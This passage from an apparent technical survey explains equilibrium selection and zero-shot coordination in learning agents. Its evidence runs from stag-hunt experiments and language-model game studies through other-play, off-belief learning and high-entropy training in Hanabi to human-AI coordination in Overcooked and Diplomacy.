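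Condorelli and Furlan describe this as a lack of learning, which is fair for the games as a whole. But in unfamiliar games with several equilibria, the average regret was only 0.021, so these networks were usually close to some equilibrium. Their strategies differed from the original pair's by 0.374 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.482. This is almost exactly what would result if the two pairs' strategies were identical in 63% of the games and completely different in the other 37%. The most likely explanation is that the narrowly trained networks had learned to play the opposite equilibrium in more than a third of these games. If so, a narrowly trained network would fail to coordinate with a network from the original pair in those games, although each plays them well with its own training partner.

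### Pre-training on stag hunts

Sampat (2026) tried to change the networks' default in *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, a student dissertation on which Condorelli advised. Sampat trained two networks first on about 2 million stag hunts and then on about 3 million random two-by-two games.

The stag hunts came in two stages. In the first, players received between 6 and 10 for hunting stag together, between 1 and 3 for hunting hare together, and between −5 and 0 for a mismatch. With such payoffs Stag is usually risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, so it was easy to learn. In the second stage, players received 5 for hunting stag together and −2 for hunting stag alone, while the value of a hare rose gradually from 1 to 4.5. If a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the partner does, Hare becomes risk-dominant once it is worth more than 1.5. At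 4.5, a hunter has to be 93% sure that the partner will hunt stag before Stag is the better choice.

The networks kept choosing Stag even when it was the riskier action. At the end of pre-training, both put more than 95% probability on the payoff-dominant action in 99.5% of the test games where payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict. They had learned to choose Stag when it was safe, and as long as the partner kept choosing it too, each network had zero regret, so training did not push it to switch.

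Training on random games then reduced the share of payoff-dominant choices to zero early on, and it stayed there. In some games the networks switched to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and in others they began to randomise. Some of the earlier tendency may have survived, because in three of the sixteen standard games used as a final test, the networks chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium over the risk-dominant one.

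The evidence comes from one reported run, and the final networks did not play well. Their regret on random games averaged 0.14, about halfway between equilibrium and random play. Training on 3 million random games instead of a billion cannot fully explain this, since Condorelli and Furlan's networks got their average regret down to about 0.025 within 250,000 games. Sampat's smaller networks and different update rule may also have contributed, and the pre-training may have slowed later learning. A choice counted only if both networks gave it more than 95% probability, so part of the fall to zero may mean that the networks had become less decisive. The experiment is good evidence that a habit of hunting stag can disappear under further training, but weaker evidence that risk dominance takes its place.

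### Why the mix of training games matters

Regret is zero at every equilibrium, so reducing regret doesn't favor one equilibrium over another. The outcome depends on how the two networks already tend to play when they encounter a game. Each network uses the same weights for every game, so how it tends to play a new one depends on what it learned from games with similar payoffs. This is how networks that learned to hunt stag when hares were worth little could keep hunting stag when hares became valuable.

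Stag hunts have little influence on a network trained on random games. Condorelli and Furlan's figures imply that fewer than 2% of random two-by-two games have a payoff-dominant equilibrium that is not also risk-dominant, so the other games mostly determine the network's weights. In about half of all random games, a player has one action that is better whatever the partner does. That action also has the higher average payoff across the partner's two actions, so a network that learns to favour high averages will often be right. In the stag hunt, though, such a network will choose Hare, because Hare has the higher average.

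Changes to the weights are also more likely to move two networks from Stag to Hare than from Hare to Stag, because when a hare is worth 3, moving to Hare takes a much smaller shift in behaviour. The same imbalance leads a population of error-prone hunters to Hare in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model. This explanation fits both Condorelli and Furlan's results and Sampat's, though none of them tested it directly. It also fits Cooper and Van Huyck's finding that people learned to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when they played a changing series of games that were all stag hunts.

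### Reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error using the rewards they receive, also tend towards the safe choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports that agents that learn independently and explore converge to the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. While its partner is still exploring, an agent that hunts stag often gets nothing, so it learns a low value for Stag before the two have had a chance to coordinate. The paper describes several well-known fixes, such as starting agents with optimistic estimates, as ways to select an equilibrium rather than better ways to learn.

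A developer's settings can determine which equilibrium agents reach. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), strongly risk-averse agents in a repeated stag hunt settled on Hare, with a combined return of about 20, while weakly risk-averse agents settled on Stag and got about 60. Making the partner's behaviour noisier sharply reduced the stag hunters' returns but barely changed the hare hunters'. Risk aversion is thus a reasonable precaution against unfamiliar partners, but it lowers returns if the partner would have cooperated.

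In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) instead changed the learning rule so that each agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns next. In stag hunts, these agents reached the cooperative equilibrium more often than ordinary learners did.

### Language models in stag hunts

Language models learn mainly from text, so their defaults may not resemble those of networks that have seen only payoff tables. Extra training on particular games changes how they play others. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of each of 49 small language models on each of 15 games, then tested every copy on all 15. The combination of training game and test game accounted for 77.1% of the variation in how much the training helped or harmed,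 while the choice of model accounted for 2.8%. But in games with several equilibria, the training targeted the equilibrium in which players randomise, so the experiment does not show what would make the models choose Stag over Hare.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, by comparing successive versions of seven small open models in several games. One was a stag hunt for groups, in which each player either takes a sure payoff or joins a project that pays somewhat more if enough others join and nothing otherwise. Copies of the same model played together for 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40 rounds. The second column below gives the chance of success at which joining becomes worthwhile.

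| Extra pay if the project succeeds | Chance of success needed | Raw models that joined | After training on demonstrations | After further training on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71% | 87% | 81% | 85% |
| 20% | 83% | 86% | 78% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% | 87% | 72% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 87% | 75% | 76% |

All the versions joined far more often than we would expect from Condorelli and Furlan's networks. The raw models joined at almost the same rate whatever the reward, which looks more like a fixed habit than a judgement about risk. Post-training made the models somewhat less likely to join and more sensitive to the reward. These are averages for groups of identical models, so they do not show how raw and post-trained models would do in the same group.

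Some language models play as though the partner's payoffs were hidden. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open models on every two-by-two game formed by ranking the outcomes from 1 to 4. Three of the models mostly chose whichever action did better against a coin-tossing partner. The researchers could work out from these models' internal activity which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but they could not do the same for the partner's payoffs. In the eighteen games with two equilibria, the three models coordinated in only 17% to 33% of pairings, whereas tossing coins would have achieved 50%. Players in the concert game can be expected to fail in this way when each considers only its own payoffs. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, reasons at length before it answers. It coordinated in 44% to 56% of pairings,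 about as often as people do, and like people it tended towards equilibria that were better for both players.

The wording of a game matters as well. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four other open models played a stag hunt with its usual name and action labels. When they answered without reasoning first, all four played an equilibrium almost exactly. The measure was distance to the nearest equilibrium, so we cannot tell from it whether they hunted stag or hare. On 48 random games with neutral labels, the best of the four came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games and the worst in none. The models' success in the stag hunt may therefore have depended more on familiar words than on the payoffs.

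More capable models also differ in their defaults. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested fifteen leading models of early 2026 on high-stakes scenarios built around simple games. In stag hunts, the models differed widely in how often they chose the cooperative action, and they often failed to coordinate. In simple coordination games, where the options are equal or nearly equal in value, they mostly picked whichever was listed first, which works only if both agents see the options in the same order.

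## The lever game and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues, who introduced zero-shot coordination in 2020, used a game to illustrate the difficulty of coordinating with a stranger. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they each score 1, or 0.9 if it is the one odd lever. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. The players share no names or positions for the levers, so they cannot tell apart the nine that are worth 1.

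A pair of agents trained by self-play settles on one of those nine levers and earns 1 every time. Agents from separate runs choose the same lever only about one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if they both pulled the odd lever, but self-play doesn't lead them to it because a pair that trains together can earn more with any of the other nine.

Training an agent to suit existing partners doesn't help either. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent paired with many self-play agents can do no better than pick one of the nine levers at random. Choosing the odd lever works only if the partner's developer also prepared their agent for unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues therefore asked what learning rule developers should agree on if they cannot coordinate their agents' strategies. They had in mind carmakers whose vehicles meet in new traffic situations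 every day.

### How other-play works

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a version of self-play that uses a game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, so that corresponding actions still lead to corresponding situations, observations and rewards. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine better levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever changes the game because their payoffs differ.

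Before each practice game, the training program draws a random symmetry for each agent and uses it to relabel everything the agent sees and does. The agents then play, and the program adjusts their strategies to raise the score, as in ordinary self-play. Suppose both have started to favour lever 3. Under the new labels, one agent's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7, so they choose the same lever only one time in nine. The odd lever is the same for both agents under every relabelling.

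Self-play looks for a pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random from all the symmetries of the game, φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after relabelling, and E_φ is the average over these draws. The formula relabels only one player because only the difference between the two players' labels matters. If both agents always pull lever 3, they score 1 in self-play but 1/9 in other-play. If they always pull the odd lever, they score 0.9 in both. Hu and colleagues trained agents with 30 random seeds, and their other-play agents learned to pull the odd lever and earned 0.9 with partners from other runs.

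Other-play does not help when every option has an exact equivalent. On the unmarked road, a randomly relabelled partner is equally likely to keep left or right, so every strategy scores exactly 0.5. The method is more useful when there is a safe alternative. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, describe a game that could represent the same road with the added option of stopping. The cars earn 2 each if they choose the same side, lose 2 each if they choose different sides, and earn 1 each if either stops. Self-play agents from different runs average 0 when paired, because half the pairs choose different sides, while other-play agents stop and earn 1 each.

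Agents can sometimes break a tie during the game itself. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) had two agents try to pick the same card out of five. Other-play stops an agent from always choosing a particular color, such as green, but gives it no other way to choose. The researchers therefore let each agent see which card its partner was attending to for seven steps before the final choice. Agents from separate runs coordinated better with this information than with other-play alone.

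### Hanabi

Most research on zero-shot coordination uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a test for AI. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each colour in order. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The team gets a point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25. Three wrong plays end the game, usually with a score of 0.

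Hints are scarce, so good players use conventions to convey more than the literal facts. A hint that a card is green might also mean it is safe to play. Self-play agents develop such conventions, but different training runs produce different ones. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

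The five colours are interchangeable in Hanabi, so there are 120 ways to relabel them. The numbers are not interchangeable, because players must play them in order. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using several network designs, and obtained these average scores:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
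| With a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods scored almost equally well in self-play. Other-play greatly improved cross-play scores, but the card-prediction task, which trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, improved them slightly more. Hu and colleagues think this task led agents to rely more on facts about the cards, which are the same in every run.

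Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a loss. They did better with the other-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The test was small, but the players had no part in the agent's training and knew nothing about its strategy.

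### When other-play has several solutions

Relabelling the colours prevents a convention like "red means play your first card", but not one that treats all the colours alike. One other-play agent trained by Hu and colleagues used every colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This convention works equally well under all 120 relabellings, but a partner from another run may interpret the hint differently.

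Treutlein and colleagues illustrated the problem with a game in which two players each choose between two identical levers, over two rounds. The players earn 1 in each round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other did. They can only choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time. If they match, they can now tell the levers apart, and can match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. If they don't match, they have to choose at random again, because the players are interchangeable too and neither has more reason than the other to follow.

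If both players follow the same rule after a match, whether to repeat or to switch, they can expect to earn 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Other-play therefore has two equally good solutions. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and their expected total is −0.5. If each developer is equally likely to end up with either rule, the average total is 0, no better than pulling levers at random. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for basic other-play in Hanabi.

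Treutlein and colleagues proposed adding a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several agents by other-play, scores them with a fixed function that ignores labels, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights, which every developer would generate from the same random seed. When each developer chose among 32 candidates, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum. They also proved that no other method does better if developers can share a learning rule but not labels.

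However, they thought this result pointed to a flaw in how researchers had defined the problem. A shared random seed is an arbitrary convention, which is what zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid. A natural principle, such as repeating whatever worked before, would suit that aim better, but some games may not have one. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the last round. Other-play uses this irrelevant difference to decide which player switches levers after a mismatch, although either could do it. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random, but no tie-breaking rule can select that strategy, because other-play never produces it.

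Harsanyi and Selten's theory always selects a single equilibrium, but Treutlein and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute for large games. Even finding all the symmetries that other-play needs can be difficult. They note that this task is computationally equivalent to deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels.

### Off-belief learning

Self-play agents develop conventions because they learn to read meaning into their partner's past actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how agents interpret these actions. Their agent interprets everything its partner has done so far as if it came from a fixed reference strategy, π₀. From the current turn on, it assumes that both players will follow π₁, the strategy it is learning. It values an action a after a history h as

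Q(a | h) = E_s [ reward for a in s + value of playing π₁ from then on ]

where s is the hidden state of the game, including the agent's own cards. The average is over the states that would be likely after history h if both players had been following π₀.

At the first level, π₀ chooses actions at random. If a random player hints that a card is green, the hint reveals only that the card is green, because the player didn't choose the hint for a reason. The agent can't build a secret code on top of the facts, since its partner will read its hints just as literally. Giving hints is still useful, because the partner should make good use of the facts.

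At the second level, the first-level strategy becomes π₀. The agent interprets a hint as coming from a player who shares useful facts, so it can infer that the card probably matters. Each further level adds one more such inference. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has only one solution, given the level below and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Developers who start from random play and agree on these settings should therefore reach the same strategy without listing the game's symmetries.

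In two-player Hanabi, first-level agents averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so players can get about 21 of the 25 points without any conventions. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, while other-play agents with the same network architecture averaged 24.14 and 21.77.

Off-belief learning is guaranteed to have a single solution only if players take turns. If two cars choose sides at the same moment, it is the same as self-play and can end at either convention. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the cars as if they chose one after the other, with the first choice hidden, so that the second car assumes the first chose at random. The second car then has no reason to prefer a side, so the method's only solution on the unmarked road is to pick a side at random.

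### High-entropy training

A simpler method has since achieved the highest cross-play scores in Hanabi. Entropy measures how random an agent's choices are, and developers often add a small bonus for it during training so that agents keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger than usual and, after training, had the agents always take their most probable action.

In a game with several conventions, self-play settles on whichever one is nearest to its starting point. The entropy bonus has a single maximum, at completely random play, and a large enough bonus leaves the overall training objective with only one maximum. Forkel and colleagues proved that training then leads to the same strategy from any starting point, and that this strategy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers an idealised form of training that follows a smooth path. The researchers withdrew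 an extension to ordinary training, which moves in steps, after finding a mistake, though they still expect the extension to hold.

The results with neural networks in Hanabi are very good. The entropy bonus was 0.01 in the low-entropy runs and 0.05 in the high-entropy runs, except with five players, where the high-entropy runs used 0.08.

| Players | Low entropy, self-play | Low entropy, cross-play | High entropy, self-play | High entropy, cross-play |
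|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With low entropy, larger teams almost always failed in cross-play because their agents followed several incompatible sets of conventions. With high entropy, the gap nearly disappeared for teams of up to four. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59.

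However, the method favours actions that work well with a nearly random partner. In the road game with the option to stop, choosing either side gives an average payoff of only 1/3 against a partner who picks among the three actions at random. Stopping gives 1, so the agents rightly learn to stop. Risk dominance favours Hare in the stag hunt for much the same reason.

This tendency can make agents avoid outcomes that depend on a reliable partner. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, a player can leave and earn 1 point for the team, or give up 8 points to show a hidden fact to the partner, who can use it to earn 10. Showing the fact would leave the team with 2 points, but high-entropy training teaches the player to leave because the partner might make a mistake.

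High-entropy training should also fail in the lever game, for a similar reason. With a partner who pulls all ten levers about equally often, the odd lever has an expected reward of 0.09 and each of the others has an expected reward of 0.1, so the agents would slightly favor the nine identical levers. If each agent then committed to its most probable lever, random differences in training would determine which one, and agents from separate runs would again match one time in nine.

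### How these agents do with other partners

Agents can coordinate almost perfectly with their own kind and still do badly with other partners. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish zero-shot coordination, in which the partners come from the same learning algorithm, from ad hoc teamplay, in which they may not. To test ad hoc teamplay, they trained human-like bots on more than 100,000 two-player games of Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues used these bots in November 2026, along with a bot programmed to follow conventions that human players have written down.

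| Training method | With other runs | With human-like bots | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

The bots are competent, scoring 23.80 and 21.05 in self-play. High-entropy agents agree closely with one another, but seem to agree on a way of playing that people don't use. Off-belief learning does better with the human-like bots, perhaps because it starts from the literal meaning of hints. None of the methods does well with the convention bot, which expects its partner to know a particular code. Chirra and colleagues raised the score with that bot to about 22 by combining high-entropy training with guidance from a program that a language model had written from a description of the conventions.

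The ranking of the methods also changes from game to game. In the simplest version of the card game Yokai, other-play agents averaged 4.8 in cross-play, high-entropy agents 4.1 and off-belief agents 2.8. In Overcooked V2, other-play agents averaged 47 and −3 in cross-play on the two kitchen layouts where ordinary self-play agents did badly. These scores were still far below what the other-play agents got with their own training partners.

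### Can developers agree on a learning rule?

Zero-shot coordination assumes that developers who cannot coordinate their agents' strategies can still agree on how to train them. Hu and colleagues argue that such an agreement would be stable for other-play, because if one developer uses it, the other cannot do better with a different rule. But the choice of rule is then a coordination game in its own right. In the lever game, it gives each developer the following average payoffs:

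| | Partner uses other-play | Partner uses self-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Other-play** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Self-play** | 0 | 0.11 |

Both developers using self-play is also an equilibrium. An other-play agent earns nothing with a self-play partner, because it pulls the odd lever and the partner never does. Still, the decision is easy, because other-play is the better choice if the other developer has more than about an 11% chance of choosing it.

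The decision is harder in Hanabi. In the experiments on off-belief learning, agents averaged 23.76 points when both used off-belief learning, 21.77 when both used other-play, and 14.46 when fourth-level off-belief learning agents played with an agent trained by other-play. At these scores, off-belief learning is the better choice only if there is more than about a 44% chance that the other developer uses it. This threshold is rough because the mixed score comes from a single other-play agent. But two developers who each chose a good published method could easily lose about eight points because their methods differed.

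Developers would also have to agree on some details. They need the same list of symmetries for other-play, and probably the same number of levels for off-belief learning. For high-entropy training, Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with different entropy bonuses were compatible if the bonuses were high and close together, but that networks without memory needed much larger bonuses. Other details seem to matter less. The variants that Wolski and colleagues paired in Yokai all used other-play, and differences in network type and learning schedule barely affected how well they coordinated, though one team built all the variants.

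Treutlein and colleagues suggest that developers should be free to agree on high-level ideas but not on code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit the line between these is vague. If two companies can agree on the number of levels or the size of a bonus, they could often agree directly on what to do in a known situation, such as which car reverses. A common learning rule is more valuable for situations nobody has foreseen, because one agreement can cover many games.

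All these methods also assume that the players share one payoff, which gives a single score J to maximise. In the concert game, maximising the row player's payoff leads to Bach and maximising the column player's leads to Stravinsky. Developers whose principals prefer different equilibria would first have to agree on how to weight the two payoffs, and that choice could favour one of the principals.

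## Overcooked and Diplomacy

Hanabi agents coordinate well when their developers have agreed on a training method. But people who share a kitchen or a road with an AI agent have no such agreement with its developers, and they already have habits that the agent did not encounter in training. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in Overcooked, a video game about cooking as a team, and in the board game Diplomacy.

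### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, which earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens are difficult in different ways. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise.

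The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate them. One imitation became the training partner for a new agent, and another, trained on separate recordings, stood in for a person in the tests. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in, struggling to match even the score of a plain imitation of human play. The agent that had trained with an imitation did far better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

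Sixty people then played with the agents. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the agents trained only with other agents, and in the other two it scored about as well as the best of them. Its advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, probably because real people noticed an agent's habits and worked around them. The analysis excluded 41 games, many because the person was mostly testing the agent or getting in its way. When those uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

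Some of the failures look like clashes between conventions. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver the soup from that pot while the person filled the other one. In the ring, the agents kept walking in one direction and bumping into their human partners, and those pairs coordinated only because the humans gave way and switched to the agents' convention.

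### Training with many partners

Collecting human data is slow and expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a way to do without it. They first trained 32 agents by self-play from different random seeds. They saved a copy of each at the start of training, about halfway to its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners with various conventions and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn at random from this population:

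maximise E_p [ J(π, p) ]

Here π is the new agent's strategy, p is the partner, and J is the score they get together. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent must do all the adapting. If some partners go clockwise and others anticlockwise, it does best to watch which way its partner is going and follow. Varied partners did not help in the lever game because the players there choose once, without seeing each other.

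With a human stand-in, this agent delivered 10.6 dishes per game. Leaving untrained and half-trained partners out of its training cut this to 4.7. Training with more partners helped up to a point, from 8.4 dishes with four self-play agents in the population to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. In a study with 114 people, teams that included this agent delivered more dishes than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner. It used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

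A population like this contains only the habits that self-play produces. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which tomato soup and onion soup serve the same purpose, but tomato soup takes more work. Self-play partners all learn to make onion soup, so an agent trained with them disrupts the plans of a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes.

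Different random seeds may also produce the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method for making the training partners different. In a test with 25 people in the ring kitchen, the agent trained this way was the only one of four to beat the average score of people who played with an expert human (3.25).

### How much of the gap comes from conventions

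An agent can also fail with a stranger even when success doesn't depend on a shared convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to name the animal. Each button has its own pair of bulbs, and pressing it lights the odd-numbered bulb for one animal and the even-numbered bulb for the other. Whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even therefore identifies the animal, whichever button Alice presses. But if Bob trains by self-play, he sees only the bulbs for his partner's favourite button, and he doesn't know how to respond when a stranger lights a different one. If he trains with an Alice who presses buttons at random, he names the animal correctly every time.

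Gessler and colleagues suspected that most failures in Overcooked were of this kind. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, and ten more whose practice games started from situations taken from games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with itself, so it could not learn a convention from a partner.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with added situations | Cross-play with added situations |
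|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the others to unfamiliar situations, and conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their argument is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly disappeared, but less so for the ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remained and the cooks must choose between two conventions. The added situations came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, so these agents were not complete strangers.

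The researchers then designed Overcooked V2 to require more coordination. The cooks see only what is near them, the recipe changes at random, and often only one cook can see it. Self-play agents learn private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on a certain counter. In the two kitchens where self-play agents averaged 36 and −81 with partners from other runs, adding situations raised the averages only to 112 and −55. Training with a small population of partners gave averages of 1 and 6. The programs that language models wrote for Chirra and colleagues have since almost closed the gap in both kitchens.

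### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that training an agent on many layouts might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* tested this idea, starting with a small game. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares, and each must reach a different square. Self-play on a single map produces rules such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fail with a partner that learned the reverse. An agent trained with many partners on that map can adapt to either rule, but fails when the squares move.

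Agents trained by self-play on random maps did well with partners from other runs, even on a map they had never seen. They scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a perfect response to the partner. Random maps probably work a little like the relabelling in other-play, because a convention such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares are side by side. The researchers then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens. People scored higher with an agent trained across these kitchens than with agents trained on a population of partners.

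However, training on random maps does not remove a convention that works on every map, such as always going to the northernmost goal. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which both agents must go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained on random maps coped with new goal positions, but their scores dropped with new partners. In Overcooked, agents trained separately in random kitchens also disagreed about which way to go round the ring.

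Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained six agents by self-play in random kitchens and saved each at three stages of training. A new agent then practised with these partners in random kitchens while learning to predict what would happen next. It scored about twice as much as agents trained on random kitchens alone when tested with new partners and new goal positions.

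In November 2026, they reported a test with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens that this agent had never seen. The agent scored higher than five earlier methods, four of which train agents for a single kitchen. It seems to adapt mainly to a partner's skill. With a well-trained partner it uses the nearest pot, and with a poorly trained one it finishes filling the other pot, so at least one soup gets made. Zhang and colleagues found less evidence that it recognises an individual partner's intentions. Its abilities still depend on the variety of partners in its training.

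### A Diplomacy agent trained from scratch

The two cooks in Overcooked share a goal, but the seven players in Diplomacy compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, so players have to form alliances even though only one of them can win. Researchers here use a version in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. Seven equally good players would each average a score of one seventh, or 14.3%.

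Alliances create many small coordination games. When two allies attack a province, one has to move in while the other supports the move, and the two orders must match. The allies can divide the roles either way, but the attack fails if each expects a different division. The choice can also affect who gains the territory, so the allies may prefer different divisions, as in the concert game.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent named DORA by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, DORA considers promising orders for every player, estimates the value of the resulting positions, and plays its part of an approximate Nash equilibrium among those orders.

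The first DORA agent played a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. This version is zero-sum, like chess, so an exact equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent, whatever their conventions. DORA averaged a score of 87% over 26 games against leading human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Its strategy was not an exact equilibrium, since an agent trained to exploit it won 86% to 91% of the time. The human players did not find this weakness, although they could play unlimited practice games.

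This safety disappears with seven players, because two of them can gain together at the expense of a third. An agent's score then depends on whether its ways of cooperating fit those of the others. To test this, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. In the table below, SearchBot is an earlier agent that looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The "human-based agent" learned by a method similar to DORA's, but started from human games and kept choosing among moves generated by a model of human play.

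| Lone agent | Six other players | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-based agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-based agent | 0.5% |

DORA and SearchBot each did worse than an equal share when playing alone against six copies of the other, which suggests that DORA was not simply weaker. By contrast, the human-based agent was clearly stronger than SearchBot and came out ahead in both arrangements. The two runs of DORA are the best evidence of incompatibility, because they used the same method and differed only in their random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues inferred that self-play had led DORA to an equilibrium very different from the one people play, and that separate runs can reach different equilibria.

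The Overcooked results suggest another explanation. Six unfamiliar players may lead a lone agent into positions it rarely saw in training, and it may play those positions badly whatever its conventions are. These tests do not separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from the effect of mismatched conventions.

### Human-regularised training

An agent that starts from human play can still become less compatible with people. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to imitate more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further through self-play. The self-play made it stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

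Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore used a model of human play throughout training. Each player maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from that model:

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward of strategy π against the other players' current strategies, τ is the model of human play, and λ sets the size of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

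D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / τ(a) ]

It is zero when the agent plays exactly like the human model, and it grows as the agent gives more probability to actions that people rarely choose. If Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, the strategy that maximises the whole expression is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp[ Q(a) / λ ]

The agent starts from how often people choose each action and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards.

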